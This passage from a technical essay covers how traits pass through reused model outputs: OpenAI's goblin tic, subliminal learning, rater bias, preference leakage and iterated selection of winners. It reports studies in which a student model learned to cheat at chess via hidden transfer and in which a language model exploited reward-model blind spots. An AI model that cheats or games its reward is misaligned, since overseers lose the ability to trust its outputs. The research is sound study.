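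OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This percentage is a share of datasets, so it can't be used as w in the formula.

Training applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could spread the habit. The reward favors a playful style, some of the rewarded outputs contain the tic, and the model starts producing it more often. Developers then reuse the model's outputs for SFT, which reinforces the tic. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Raccoons, trolls,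 ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures less after the retirement. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 did, although it never launched with the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and barred talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

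In this case, a trait entered the SFT data through reused outputs. It is unclear how much the reuse mattered, because reinforcement learning first encouraged the trait and OpenAI published no estimate of SFT's contribution. GPT-5.5's mentions of goblins may have come from the reused outputs, from the same reward during its own training, or from both. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to train a model with the creature examples removed and the reward left in place.

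Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested whether SFT alone can spread such a habit. They had a model work the word "goblin" into its answers to varied requests, then fine-tuned two small models on those answers under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Afterwards, Qwen3-4B used the word in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts. Llama-3.1-8B used it in 60.1% and 50.5%, respectively.

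The training prompt strongly affected how far the habit spread to other prompts. When Zhao and colleagues trained the habit under a "Playful Mentor" prompt instead, its rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under others. A distinctive prompt therefore limits how much of the habit appears elsewhere, and developers lose that protection if they reuse outputs written under such a prompt with a generic one. The experiment is an extreme case because every demonstration was written to contain the word, so its results can't be used to predict what happens when 5% of them do. Mixing in answers that the original model gave without a system prompt cut the rate under other prompts to about 5% in both models.

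### How much of its generator a student inherits

Most generator traits are subtle, but they are easy to detect statistically. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses from each of five chat models, including 2024 versions of ChatGPT and Claude. A classifier trained on most of these responses correctly identified the source of 97.1% of the rest, compared with 20% for guessing. Words and phrases that helped distinguish the models included "certainly" and "overall" in ChatGPT's answers and "according to" and "based on" in Claude's.

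The differences extend beyond stock phrases. Accuracy was still 88.9% after the researchers shuffled the words of each response, and above 91% after another model paraphrased the responses or translated them into Chinese. When they replaced every word with a placeholder, leaving only the formatting, accuracy was 73.1%.

By contrast, answers from the same generator are hard to tell apart. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote responses with two different sampling methods, the classifier separated them with at most 59.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A rater who compares two answers from one generator therefore has little chance to reject the traits that identify that generator.

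Sun, Yin and colleagues also showed that SFT passes these traits on. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on responses from a Llama model and another on responses from a Gemma model. The classifier told the two students apart 98.9% of the time. In the reverse experiment, they fine-tuned a Llama model and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT dialogues, and classification accuracy fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. After SFT, a student's style depended more on the source of its demonstrations than on which model was fine-tuned. No rater selected these demonstrations, but the formula implies that choosing winners would have left the irrelevant traits just as common.

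### Length, structure and flattery

Some traits do affect the choice, and preference data gives realistic values of w. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. When only one of the two answers had the feature, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time for list-style formatting and 54.4% for technical jargon. If half of a generator's answers have the feature, these rates would raise its share among winners to 57.8% for lists and 52.2% for jargon.

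These rates reflect both the appeal of the feature and whatever else came with it. To isolate the feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite answers to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They used 100 queries for each feature, and three people judged each pair. They also tested four reward models and three large chat models as judges. The models preferred the version with lists 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

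Whether an irrelevant trait is selected for can depend on the rater. The chat models preferred the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. If 10% of a generator's answers flatter the user, human raters would leave that share at 10%, but a chat model with w = 0.8 would raise it to 15.4%. The reward models, however, preferred flattering answers about as often as people did.

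Length varies continuously, so it needs a different formula. Suppose length and the rater's overall impression are normally distributed with correlation ρ. The rater then picks the longer answer with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, and winners are on average 0.56ρ standard deviations longer than the generator's usual answer. If a rater picks the longer answer 60% of the time, ρ is 0.31. If answers average 300 words with a standard deviation of 100, winners then average about 317 words.

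A preference for longer answers adds little length in one round of pairwise comparison. A 300-word winner is that long mostly because the generator tends to write answers of about that length, so if an expert would have written 150 words, choosing between two of the generator's answers will hardly help. Selection can affect length more with larger batches or repeated rounds.

### Preference leakage between related models

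*Preference leakage* is a judge's bias toward models trained on data written by the judge or a related model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers, then had the three generators judge the students against one another.

Their leakage score compares a judge's win rate for its own student with the average win rate that student gets from both judges. The difference is calculated as a percentage of that average, then averaged over the two judges. For example, if each judge gives its own student 62% and the other judge gives that student 38%, the average is 50% and the score is 24%.

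With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. With Qwen-2.5-14B, the pattern was the same. The bias is therefore common but not universal. For the first of these pairings, Li and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the generator:

| Relation between generator and judge | Leakage score |
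|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator fine-tuned on the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The judges seemed to favor their own students' answers without recognizing them. When asked to identify those answers, they did no better than chance, although a small trained classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing their formatting cut it to 9.8%.

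The score was 23.6% for SFT and 5.2% for DPO. The SFT students copied the generator's text, while the DPO students first learned from human-written answers and then wrote their own pairs, which the generator only judged. The gap therefore doesn't show that DPO resists leakage, but it suggests that copying a model's text transmits far more of its style than following its choices does.

When a developer selects winners, the effect depends on where the candidates come from. If one generator writes both candidates, they share its style, so a related rater's preference for that style doesn't give either much advantage. If several generators compete, the rater may favor outputs from the model it is related to, which raises w for all of that model's traits at once. In both cases, a student trained on the winners may be overrated when a model related to the generator compares it with other models.

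### Traits that no reader can see

A student can also acquire a trait from text that appears unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A system prompt tells a model that it loves cats, for example, and the model then continues sequences of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything else, then run SFT on a copy of the original model, without the cat prompt, using the remaining outputs. When asked for its favorite animal, the student names cats more often than before.

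Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The cat prompt shifts the teacher's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student can reproduce those numbers by learning the same shift, which also affects what it says about animals. When the researchers removed this direction while the teacher was writing, students acquired almost none of the trait. Adding the direction without any cat prompt was enough for students to acquire it.

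The student usually has to share the teacher's base model because another model represents cats by a different direction, so training on the same numbers doesn't move it toward cats. In a test with Qwen and OLMo models, applying a model's own trait direction helped it predict text that it had written under that trait. Applying OLMo's directions to OLMo made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

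The effect is also fragile. In both studies it occurred only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them, and disappeared when training changed all the weights. Nief and colleagues found that it also depended on the prompt. In one case, training raised a model's mentions of wolves from 8.9% to 50.4% under the system prompt used in training, but only to 12.9% with an empty one. Cloud and colleagues found more consistent effects through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public.

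Skills and other behaviors can pass from teacher to student this way, as well as a preference for certain animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer 11,000 ordinary instructions, leaving out anything about counting or spelling. SFT on those answers raised a student's counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. In a similar experiment, SFT on the original model's own answers left accuracy at 26.6%. Another student, trained on number sequences, answered in French 23.5% of the time when a prompt contained a woman's name and never when it contained a man's. A third, also trained on numbers, cheated in 58.3% of chess games, up from 10.9%.

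The letter-counting result is the most relevant to reused winners, because the student was trained only on the teacher's finished text. The French and chess results quoted here came from training on the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which a file of winners doesn't contain. On a harder task, predicting the outputs of a random neural network, training on text alone taught the student the answer format but not the task. All these students were trained with LoRA, so the results don't show that the effect also occurs with full fine-tuning.

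#### Hidden traits of the rater

In these experiments the teacher wrote the text. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) is closer to selecting winners because a neutral model wrote the number sequences. The judge, a copy of the same model, compared five sequences for each prompt. The winner was the sequence whose probability under the judge rose most when a prompt told the judge to love a particular animal. Because the model that wrote the sequences was neutral, the trait could reach the student only through the choice of winners.

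SFT on the winners shifted the student's preference slightly toward the judge's animal. Magistrali and colleagues measured the gap between students trained on the highest- and lowest-ranked sequences. With SFT, the gap on their scale was 1.22 for cats, 2.26 for lions and 1.35 for pandas. With DPO, it was 13.34, 13.24 and 1.36. This fits the earlier calculation. The neutral generator had no animal preference to pass on, so SFT transferred only the small preference introduced by selection, which DPO amplified for cats and lions.

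The judge's internal probabilities determined those winners. When the judge gave an ordinary verdict between two answers, the results were weak and often went in the wrong direction. Most developers rely on ordinary verdicts, so the study gives little reason to think that these transmit much of a rater's hidden preferences.

A judge's scores can have a similar effect in reinforcement learning. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), student models wrote lists of invented syllables or numbers, and a judge model with a favorite animal scored each list by the probability it assigned to that list. The student picked up the judge's preference in 17 of 48 combinations of model, task and animals. Removing the part of the reward that depended on the animal removed the effect. Most shifts were small, and Kim and Choi detected none with judges from another model family.

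Strong selection can transfer a trait even without a shared model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method from Aden-Ali and colleagues that scores existing preference pairs by how much a trait-inducing prompt would strengthen a model's preference for the winner. In one application, it kept 25,000 of 740,000 pairs. The selected pairs look unrelated to the trait, yet DPO on them instills it even in different student models. Keeping 3.4% of the data can make a rare pattern almost 30 times as common, whereas choosing between two outputs can at most double its frequency.

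### When the student is also the generator

Inheritance doesn't change a trait's rate in a student that already shows the trait as often as the generator does. If the generator itself is the student, ideal SFT on the winners raises a 5% trait with w = 0.6 to 5.95%, and the 0.95-point increase comes from selection. A different student that shows the trait in 0.1% of its answers would also move to 5.95%, about a 60-fold increase. It would also lose some of its own habits, including good ones.

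The same holds for traits that nobody can name. When a model π trains on its own unselected outputs, the updates cancel on average at the start, because the expected value of ∇ log π(y | x) is zero when y comes from π. If the outputs are winners, the average update is

2 Cov[a(y), ∇ log π(y | x)]

where a(y) is the average win probability. Only features that go with winning push the model in any direction, so an invisible trait with no connection to the rater's choices has no effect. Real training is less tidy, as the small loss from SFT on a Llama model's own answers in Geng and colleagues' experiment showed.

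Demonstrations are riskier when they come from a model closely related to the student than when they come from the student itself. Visible traits pass to any student, but subliminal learning, which transmits traits that aren't visible in the demonstrations, mostly requires the generator and student to share a base model and differ in some way. An earlier version of the student with different training meets both conditions, and so does the same model under a special system prompt. The older models whose top-rated samples trained OpenAI's text-davinci-002 may have included such generators.

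Traits inherited from a different generator can also be harmless or even useful. A student may need a consistent answer format, and a preference for "certainly" barely affects users. The harm comes from traits that matter and that the rater can't see or can't avoid, such as invented citations, misplaced confidence or a missing safety question. These are a problem even when the student already has them. If the generator never asks about kidney disease, training it on its own winners doesn't make that omission worse, but an expert's demonstrations would have taught it to ask.

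## What happens when winners are recycled over many rounds

One round of selection barely changes a trait that the rater mildly likes, but developers can repeat the process. In RAFT and ReST, a model trained on one set of winners generates the candidates for the next. Ferbach and colleagues analyze a version of this loop in which each model learns only from its predecessor's winners.

### Where the loop leads

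Suppose a rater with a fixed reward r picks one of K outputs under the Bradley-Terry model, and the next generator reproduces the distribution of the picks exactly, as ideal SFT would. Each round multiplies an output's probability by less than K, so t rounds multiply it by less than K^t. With pairs (K = 2), the limit is a factor of 2 after one round and 1,024 after ten, so repeated rounds can raise a model's win rate against the original above two-thirds, the maximum for a single round.

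Each round raises the average reward unless all outputs are already equally good. To see why for a pair, write u for e^r. The first output wins with probability u₁/(u₁ + u₂), so the winner's u is on average higher than the pair's mean by

(u₁ − u₂)² / (2(u₁ + u₂))

The gain is larger when the two outputs differ more. Averaging over all possible pairs gives the simplest case of a theorem that Ferbach and colleagues prove for any K:

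E_{t+1}[e^r] ≥ E_t[e^r] + ((K − 1)/K) · Var_t[e^r] / e^(r*)

Here r* is the highest reward of any output the first model can write. Ferbach and colleagues describe this as reward rising in proportion to its variance, but the formula gives only a lower bound on the gain.

The average can never exceed the maximum, so the gains from all rounds have a finite sum. The variances must then have a finite sum too, which means the variance falls to zero. In the long run, the rater sees no difference in quality between any two outputs.

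A further theorem shows that if the first model gives the highest-reward outputs some probability, the loop converges to those outputs alone, in the same proportions as the first model produced them. Even good answers that the rater scored slightly lower disappear.

With many candidates per round, the loop resembles RLHF. As K grows, each round multiplies an output's probability by a factor proportional to e^r, so after t rounds

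p_t(y) ∝ p₀(y) · e^(t·r(y))

RLHF with a penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting model has the ideal solution p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β), rescaled to add up to 1. Recycling winners for t rounds gives the same distribution when β = 1/t. Ten rounds therefore act like a penalty of 0.1 that the developer never set, and every further round weakens it.

### A mild preference over ten rounds

Suppose 5% of the first model's outputs have a trait. Applying the one-round trait formula repeatedly gives the shares below, which depend on how often outputs with the trait beat outputs without it.

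| Comparisons won by the trait | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.05% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 60% | 5.95% | 11.7% | 25.3% | 71.3% |
| 70% | 6.9% | 23.1% | 67.9% | 99.6% |

If the rater prefers outputs with the trait 60% of the time, the trait reaches about a quarter of outputs after ten rounds. Growth is slow at first because nearly all outputs lack the trait, so the reward varies little. Growth is fastest when half the outputs have the trait. If the rater chose from an unlimited number of candidates instead of two, the trait would reach 75% of outputs after ten rounds, the same share that ideal DPO reached at β = 0.1.

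The first row of the table may matter more for safety. If raters slightly dislike a rare but useful habit, such as asking about kidney disease, ten rounds remove most of it.

The calculation assumes that the rater's preference stays the same. Raters who see goblins in every fourth answer may tire of them, which would slow the growth. Developers also tend to run fewer rounds than the calculation covers. Llama 2 went through five versions, and five rounds would take the trait to about 12%.

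Ferbach and colleagues observed this kind of growth in images. They trained a generator on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, then retrained it for ten rounds on selected outputs. In each round, it made 50,000 images and they kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's estimated probability that an image showed an airplane, the generator ended up making almost only airplanes.

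In the second experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the class. This reward wasn't tied to any particular class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes became steadily more unequal. Three repeat runs gave similar results. The experiment shows how a reward that seems neutral can amplify a bias, but it used small images, so we can infer little from it about how fast this happens in text.

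### Errors that accumulate and errors that average out

The reward in these theorems is the one that explains the rater's choices, including the rater's errors. If a rater overvalues a confident tone, the loop maximizes quality plus confident tone.

Errors unrelated to the text have a much smaller effect. In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) add a random term to each output's reward to represent disagreement between raters and inconsistency within a single rater. They prove that if this term has the same distribution for every output, the loop converges to the same outputs as it would without noise.

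Random errors also cause some drift when the number of winners is limited, but the drift is small. If each round uses 10,000 winners, chance moves the share of a 5% trait by about 0.2 percentage points per round. Ten of these moves in random directions typically add up to about 0.7 points, whereas a 60% win rate adds 20 points over the same ten rounds.

Random errors matter if they are larger for some outputs than for others. Zhao, Fu and Pham show that, with an unlimited number of candidates, the loop maximizes e^r multiplied by the average of e^ε, where r is the reward and ε is the random error. If ε is normal with mean zero and standard deviation s, this is the same as adding s²/2 to the reward. An output with s = 1 would therefore replace one whose reward is 0.4 higher but on which all raters agree (s = 0).

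Zhao, Fu and Pham also prove that an arbitrarily small systematic error can completely change which outputs survive, as long as some outputs are nearly as good as the best. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1.00, the next best has 0.99, and the rater overrates the second by 0.02. The second output eventually takes over, which lowers quality by only 0.01. Even with unlimited candidates, it needs about 220 rounds to go from an equal share to 90%. A large error, by contrast, can make the outputs much worse within a few rounds.

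Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove a related result for linear regression. A verifier accepts synthetic data points that roughly fit its own estimate of the regression coefficients, and each round refits the model to the accepted points. As the number of accepted points grows, the model converges to the verifier's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence without changing the endpoint. If the verifier is slightly biased, the model can improve at first, because filtering removes noise, and later stall or get worse because of the bias.

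Two small experiments by Yi and colleagues fit this pattern:

- They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the 10% of its images that a classifier judged most realistic. With a classifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator came close to one trained on all of those images, with an error score of 21.2 against 17.6. Weaker classifiers led to an early plateau or a decline.
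- SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, summarized news articles for 15 rounds. Training on the 12.5% of summaries that best matched human-written ones improved its scores at first, and then they leveled off. Without selection, they barely changed.

The summarization test is a favorable case for selection because comparing outputs with human-written summaries provides information that a rater choosing between two answers usually lacks.

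Chance can also eliminate rare outputs for good, even if no one selects winners. This contributes to *model collapse*, the decline of models trained repeatedly on their own outputs. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traced one form of rapid collapse in language models to sampling software that gave every request in a batch the same random numbers and repeated them in each generation, which made a few phrases spread quickly. Without the repetition, five models drifted slowly, while three others became incoherent even though their diversity scores stayed high. An experiment on recycled winners therefore needs a comparison run without selection, because researchers may otherwise blame the rater for a fault in the sampler.

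### Adding data from outside the loop

Developers can prevent full collapse by adding *reference data* in every round, such as human writing or outputs from the first model. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of the reference data if winners make up less than 1/K of the training set. Zhao, Fu and Pham prove that, under the same condition, the loop settles on a single distribution wherever it starts and small changes in the reward have small effects.

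Zhao, Fu and Pham's convergence result requires reference data to make up more than half of the training set when the rater picks from two outputs, and more than three quarters when the rater picks from four. They leave open whether the loop also converges with less reference data. They show that with unlimited candidates, any share of first-model outputs is enough, provided the first model sometimes writes the highest-reward outputs.

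Convergence doesn't mean that a trait stays rare. In the 5% example with a 60% win rate, the trait's final share depends on how much of each training set comes from the first model:

| Share of first-model outputs | Final share of the trait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6.2% |
| 20% | 15% |
| 10% | 50% |

Expert demonstrations work better than first-model outputs because they don't contain the generator's habits. If experts never show the trait, it eventually disappears when their writing makes up more than one sixth of each training set. Experts can also introduce content the generator never writes. Suppose experts always ask about kidney disease, the first model never does, and raters have no preference. With 10% expert data in each round, 65% of outputs would include the question after ten rounds. These calculations assume the same idealized training as the theorems.

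In their third CIFAR-10 experiment, Ferbach and colleagues used two real images for every winner. The classes stayed roughly balanced, and the average reward still rose before leveling off. Real data gave less protection against deliberate manipulation. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), malicious choices still misdirected a CIFAR-10 generator after the researchers added a limited amount of real data.

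### Raters with different tastes

In Zhao, Fu and Pham's theory, raters share one reward and differ only by random noise, so the loop still collapses without reference data. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) consider raters who want different things in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*. Each round selects outputs using one group's reward with probability q and the other group's reward otherwise. They prove that the model can keep producing both groups' favorite outputs, with the first group's share close to q.

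The theorem requires that the two groups' favorites don't overlap, that each group gives the other's favorites much lower rewards, and that outputs suiting neither group become rarer in every round. For example, suppose the raters are evenly split, and each group's reward boosts the other group's favorites at most a tenth as much as its own. Each group's favorites then eventually make up between 44% and 56% of outputs.

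The proof also assumes a very large number of candidates, and the result fails for pairs. If 30% of raters always prefer formal answers and the rest always prefer casual ones, formal answers win 30% of mixed comparisons. The trait formula then applies with w = 0.3, and formal answers die out. Falahati and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it can be extended to larger batches. When preferences are this strong, a minority's preferred style can recover after becoming rare only if the minority makes up more than 1/K of raters, where K is the number of candidates. With four candidates, the style preferred by a 30% minority survives, but in only about 12% of outputs.

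Falahati and colleagues tested their theory on CIFAR-10, with rewards that each favored one class. They measured diversity by entropy, which is 0 if all images belong to one class and 2.30 if the ten classes are equally common. The final entropy was 0.03 with one preference, 1.10 with two equally common ones and 1.69 with five. This supports the claim that balanced disagreement preserves diversity.

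The results for unequal groups are less encouraging. With a 70–30 split between two preferences, entropy was only 0.04. If the minority's favorite class had kept 30% of the images, entropy would have been at least 0.61, so the loop had nearly eliminated one of the two favorite classes. A test with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, used two target lengths for its answers. Answer lengths stayed more varied when the targets were further apart.

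The order of selection can matter too. *The Alignment Game* (2025), by the same researchers, studies a loop in which a model's owner selects outputs first and the public selects second. Going first gives the owner extra influence. Depending on how their preferences relate, the loop ends in collapse onto a consensus, a lowest-common-denominator compromise, or refinement led by the owner.

### Preferences that change with the model

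People may come to prefer what a model often shows them. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, represent this by moving the rater's preferences slightly toward the model's average output after each round. They prove that when training uses only winners, any output with distinctive features can take over if the model already writes it often enough and raters already like it enough. The final result then depends on early advantages, and the loop does not maximize any fixed reward. When training also includes enough reference data, the loop reaches the same endpoint from any start.

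In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, raters who initially favored airplanes raised the share of airplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the raters initially favored cats, cats became the dominant class instead. With 90% real data, the classes stayed close to evenly represented in both cases.

This is weak evidence about changing preferences because the preferences hardly changed. They moved only 1% of the way toward the model's average in each round, so the original preference still had 82% of its weight at the end. Fixed preferences would probably have produced much the same result. The theorem also can't explain why 90% real data was enough. At the settings used, it guarantees a single endpoint only if winners make up less than one ten-billionth of the training data, so the evidence for a practical mixture comes only from the experiments.

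Developers can also retrain the reward model between rounds of reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues extended their scaling formula to this case. Under simplifying assumptions, it predicts that splitting the same amount of optimization among k fresh reward models raises the final gold reward by an amount proportional to log k, but doesn't reduce the regressional part of the error. In the simulations of *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), new reward models reduced overoptimization from round to round, though the improvements started to level off after three rounds.

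Retraining the reward model can also make its errors worse. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows how a language model can exploit a reward model's blind spots and produce poor outputs that receive high rewards. Feedback on those outputs then reinforces the same errors in the next reward model. The paper's remedy prevented this in tests that included Llama-3.2-1B, by making training account for the language model's effect on future reward models. New comparisons therefore help only if they reveal the reward model's mistakes, and a rater who shares those mistakes will confirm them in every round.

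## The econometric model of sample selection applied to winners

A rater's mistakes are hard to detect in a file of winners, because the file contains scores only for outputs the rater liked. Economists had the same problem with wages, which surveys record only for people who work.

### Wages seen only for people who work

Suppose an economist wants to estimate the wage each woman in a population could earn, given her schooling and age. A woman takes a job only if the offer is above the lowest wage she would accept. Women with jobs therefore tend to have better offers than their schooling and age predict, and a regression on workers alone overstates what women without jobs could earn.

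Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated this as a regression with a missing variable. The model has two parts. The *selection equation* describes who enters the sample:

s = 1 if wγ + u > 0, and s = 0 otherwise

The *outcome equation* describes what the survey measures:

y = xβ + ε, observed only if s = 1

Here s is 1 for a woman who works, and y is her wage. The lists w and x contain her measured characteristics, and γ and β are the weights on them. The errors u and ε stand for everything else that affects her decision to work and her wage. Heckman's correction assumes that both errors are normal, with some correlation ρ, and sets the standard deviation of u to 1. The average wage among workers is then

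E[y | x, w, s = 1] = xβ + c·M(wγ), with M(z) = φ(z)/Φ(z)

where c is ρ times the standard deviation of ε, φ is the standard normal density, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. M is the *inverse Mills ratio*. It equals 0.20 for a woman whose predicted chance of working was 90%, 0.80 at 50% and 1.75 at 10%. A woman who works against a prediction of 10% must have had strong reasons that the economist didn't measure. If such reasons go with high wages, hers is probably well above what her characteristics predict.

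The *two-step estimator* follows from this formula. The economist first fits a probit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to all the women and uses it to calculate M for each worker. She then regresses the workers' wages on x and M. The coefficient on M estimates c, and if the assumptions hold, the estimate of β no longer has selection bias.

To work well, the method needs an *exclusion restriction*, a variable in w that affects selection but has no direct effect on the outcome. The traditional choice is the number of young children, on the assumption that children affect whether a woman works but not what employers offer her. Women with the same schooling and age can then have different chances of working, and any difference in average wages between these groups is evidence of selection. Without such a variable, M depends on the same characteristics as the wage, and the model can separate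 the effect of selection from the direct effects of those characteristics only because M is a curved function of them.

### The comparison as a selection equation

No published work appears to have applied a sample selection model to reused winners, so the application here is a proposal. The nearest uses in machine learning concern search results. *Correcting for Selection Bias in Learning-to-rank Systems* (Ovaisi, Ahsan and colleagues, 2020) adapted Heckman's two steps to clicks, which exist only for documents the system showed. The first step predicts whether the system showed a document, and the second predicts clicks. The corrected rankings were more accurate than those of existing methods unless users strongly favored the top positions. *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank Systems* (2025) also corrects click data in two stages. In both studies,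 "selected" means shown to the user, whereas winners are selected by a rater's preference.

Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, describe a comparison in causal terms, with the pair of responses as the treatment and the preference as the outcome. They mention work by Xia and colleagues that removes bias during alignment using instrumental variables, which are closely related to exclusion restrictions. But they list explicit models of missing preference data as a direction for future research.

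| | Wages | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A woman | One output of a generator |
| Selection | She takes a job | A rater prefers it to its opponent |
| Outcome | Her wage | Its score on an absolute scale |
| Missing outcomes | Wages of women without jobs | Scores of losers |
| Exclusion restriction | Young children | The opponent |

Scores exist only for winners if, for example, the rater grades only the chosen answer or the developer pays experts to grade only the answers that will become demonstrations.

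Write the rater's impression of output i as r_i + e_i. The first part is the reward that a developer would predict from features of the output, for example with a reward model. The second part is the unexplained judgement, which covers everything else that moves the rater. Output 1 wins if r₁ + e₁ is greater than r₂ + e₂. The outcome equation is

score_i = f_i + ε_i

where f_i is the average score of all the generator's outputs to that prompt with the same features. Selection biases the scores if e_i and ε_i are correlated, which can happen in two ways. Real quality that the features miss will raise both the rater's impression and the score. If the same rater supplies the score, so will the rater's error.

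The selection model assumes that a rater's choices are partly unpredictable. When a reward model picks the highest-scoring output, the score fully determines the choice, so e_i is zero. The developer then knows the selection rule exactly, and any error is already part of the reward score.

### How much unexplained judgement a win implies

The Bradley-Terry model describes the rater's choices exactly if each e_i is an independent draw from a *Gumbel distribution*, a bell-shaped curve with a longer upper tail. Under this assumption, the higher of the two impressions also has a Gumbel distribution, shifted by ln(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), whichever output it belongs to. The mean of a standard Gumbel distribution is about 0.577, so the winner's average impression is

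E[r₁ + e₁ | output 1 wins] = ln(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) + 0.577

Subtracting r₁ leaves the winner's average error. Subtracting the ordinary mean of 0.577 then leaves the excess due to selection:

ln(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) − r₁ = −ln P

where P is the winner's predicted chance of winning, exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) proves the same formula for any number of options.

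In Bradley-Terry reward units, the excess is 0.11 for a winner with a 90% predicted chance of winning, 0.69 at 50% and 2.30 at 10%. Unexplained judgement is therefore greatest when the less likely output wins. Because such wins are rare, the average excess over both possible results is highest when the outputs are evenly matched, at 0.69, and only 0.33 when one has a 90% chance.

In the two-step estimator, −ln P replaces the inverse Mills ratio, where P is an output's predicted chance of winning. The developer first fits a model to predict which outputs win, then regresses the winners' scores on their features and −ln P. Hu and Tang's normal-error model shrinks a winner's measured lead, whereas calculating −ln P requires only P.

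#### From electric appliances to pairs of answers

Economists already use this logit version of Heckman's correction for choices among several options. It comes from McFadden and Dubin (1984), *An Econometric Analysis of Residential Electric Appliance Holdings and Consumption*, a study of which appliances households buy and how much electricity they use. A family that expects to need a lot of heat may choose a different heater, so estimates of how prices and incomes affect demand are biased if they treat the choice as unrelated to later use. According to *Consumer Durable Choice and the Demand for Electricity*, the 1984 paper also states the average errors that a logit choice implies.

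The method allows the outcome to depend on the errors of every option, including those not chosen. For a pair, the correction is

c₁·(−ln P) + c₂·(1 − P) ln(1 − P) / P

c₂ multiplies the loser's average excess error, which is negative. The original version requires the coefficients to sum to zero, so c₂ would be −c₁. For answers, this would mean a winner's quality falls as the rater's unexplained liking for its opponent rises. An answer's quality shouldn't depend on its opponent, so c₂ should be zero, and the sum-to-zero restriction doesn't suit winners.

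In *Selection Bias Corrections Based on the Multinomial Logit Model*, Bourguignon, Fournier and Gurgand (2007) compared the available methods on simulated data and found that dropping this restriction made the estimates more robust. In many cases, they preferred McFadden and Dubin's method or Dahl's more flexible one to Lee's older method, which economists used most often. Dahl's method estimates the shape of the correction from the data instead of fixing it in advance.

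The corrections also worked fairly well when choices violated *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the logit assumption that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. A batch can easily violate this assumption, though a single pair can't because it has no third option. If two of four answers are nearly identical, for example, they split the wins that one of them would have had alone. In a batch without such duplicates, P is the winner's predicted chance of beating all its rivals, and the winner of 16 equally promising answers has an excess error of ln 16, or 2.77.

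#### The same comparisons, different errors

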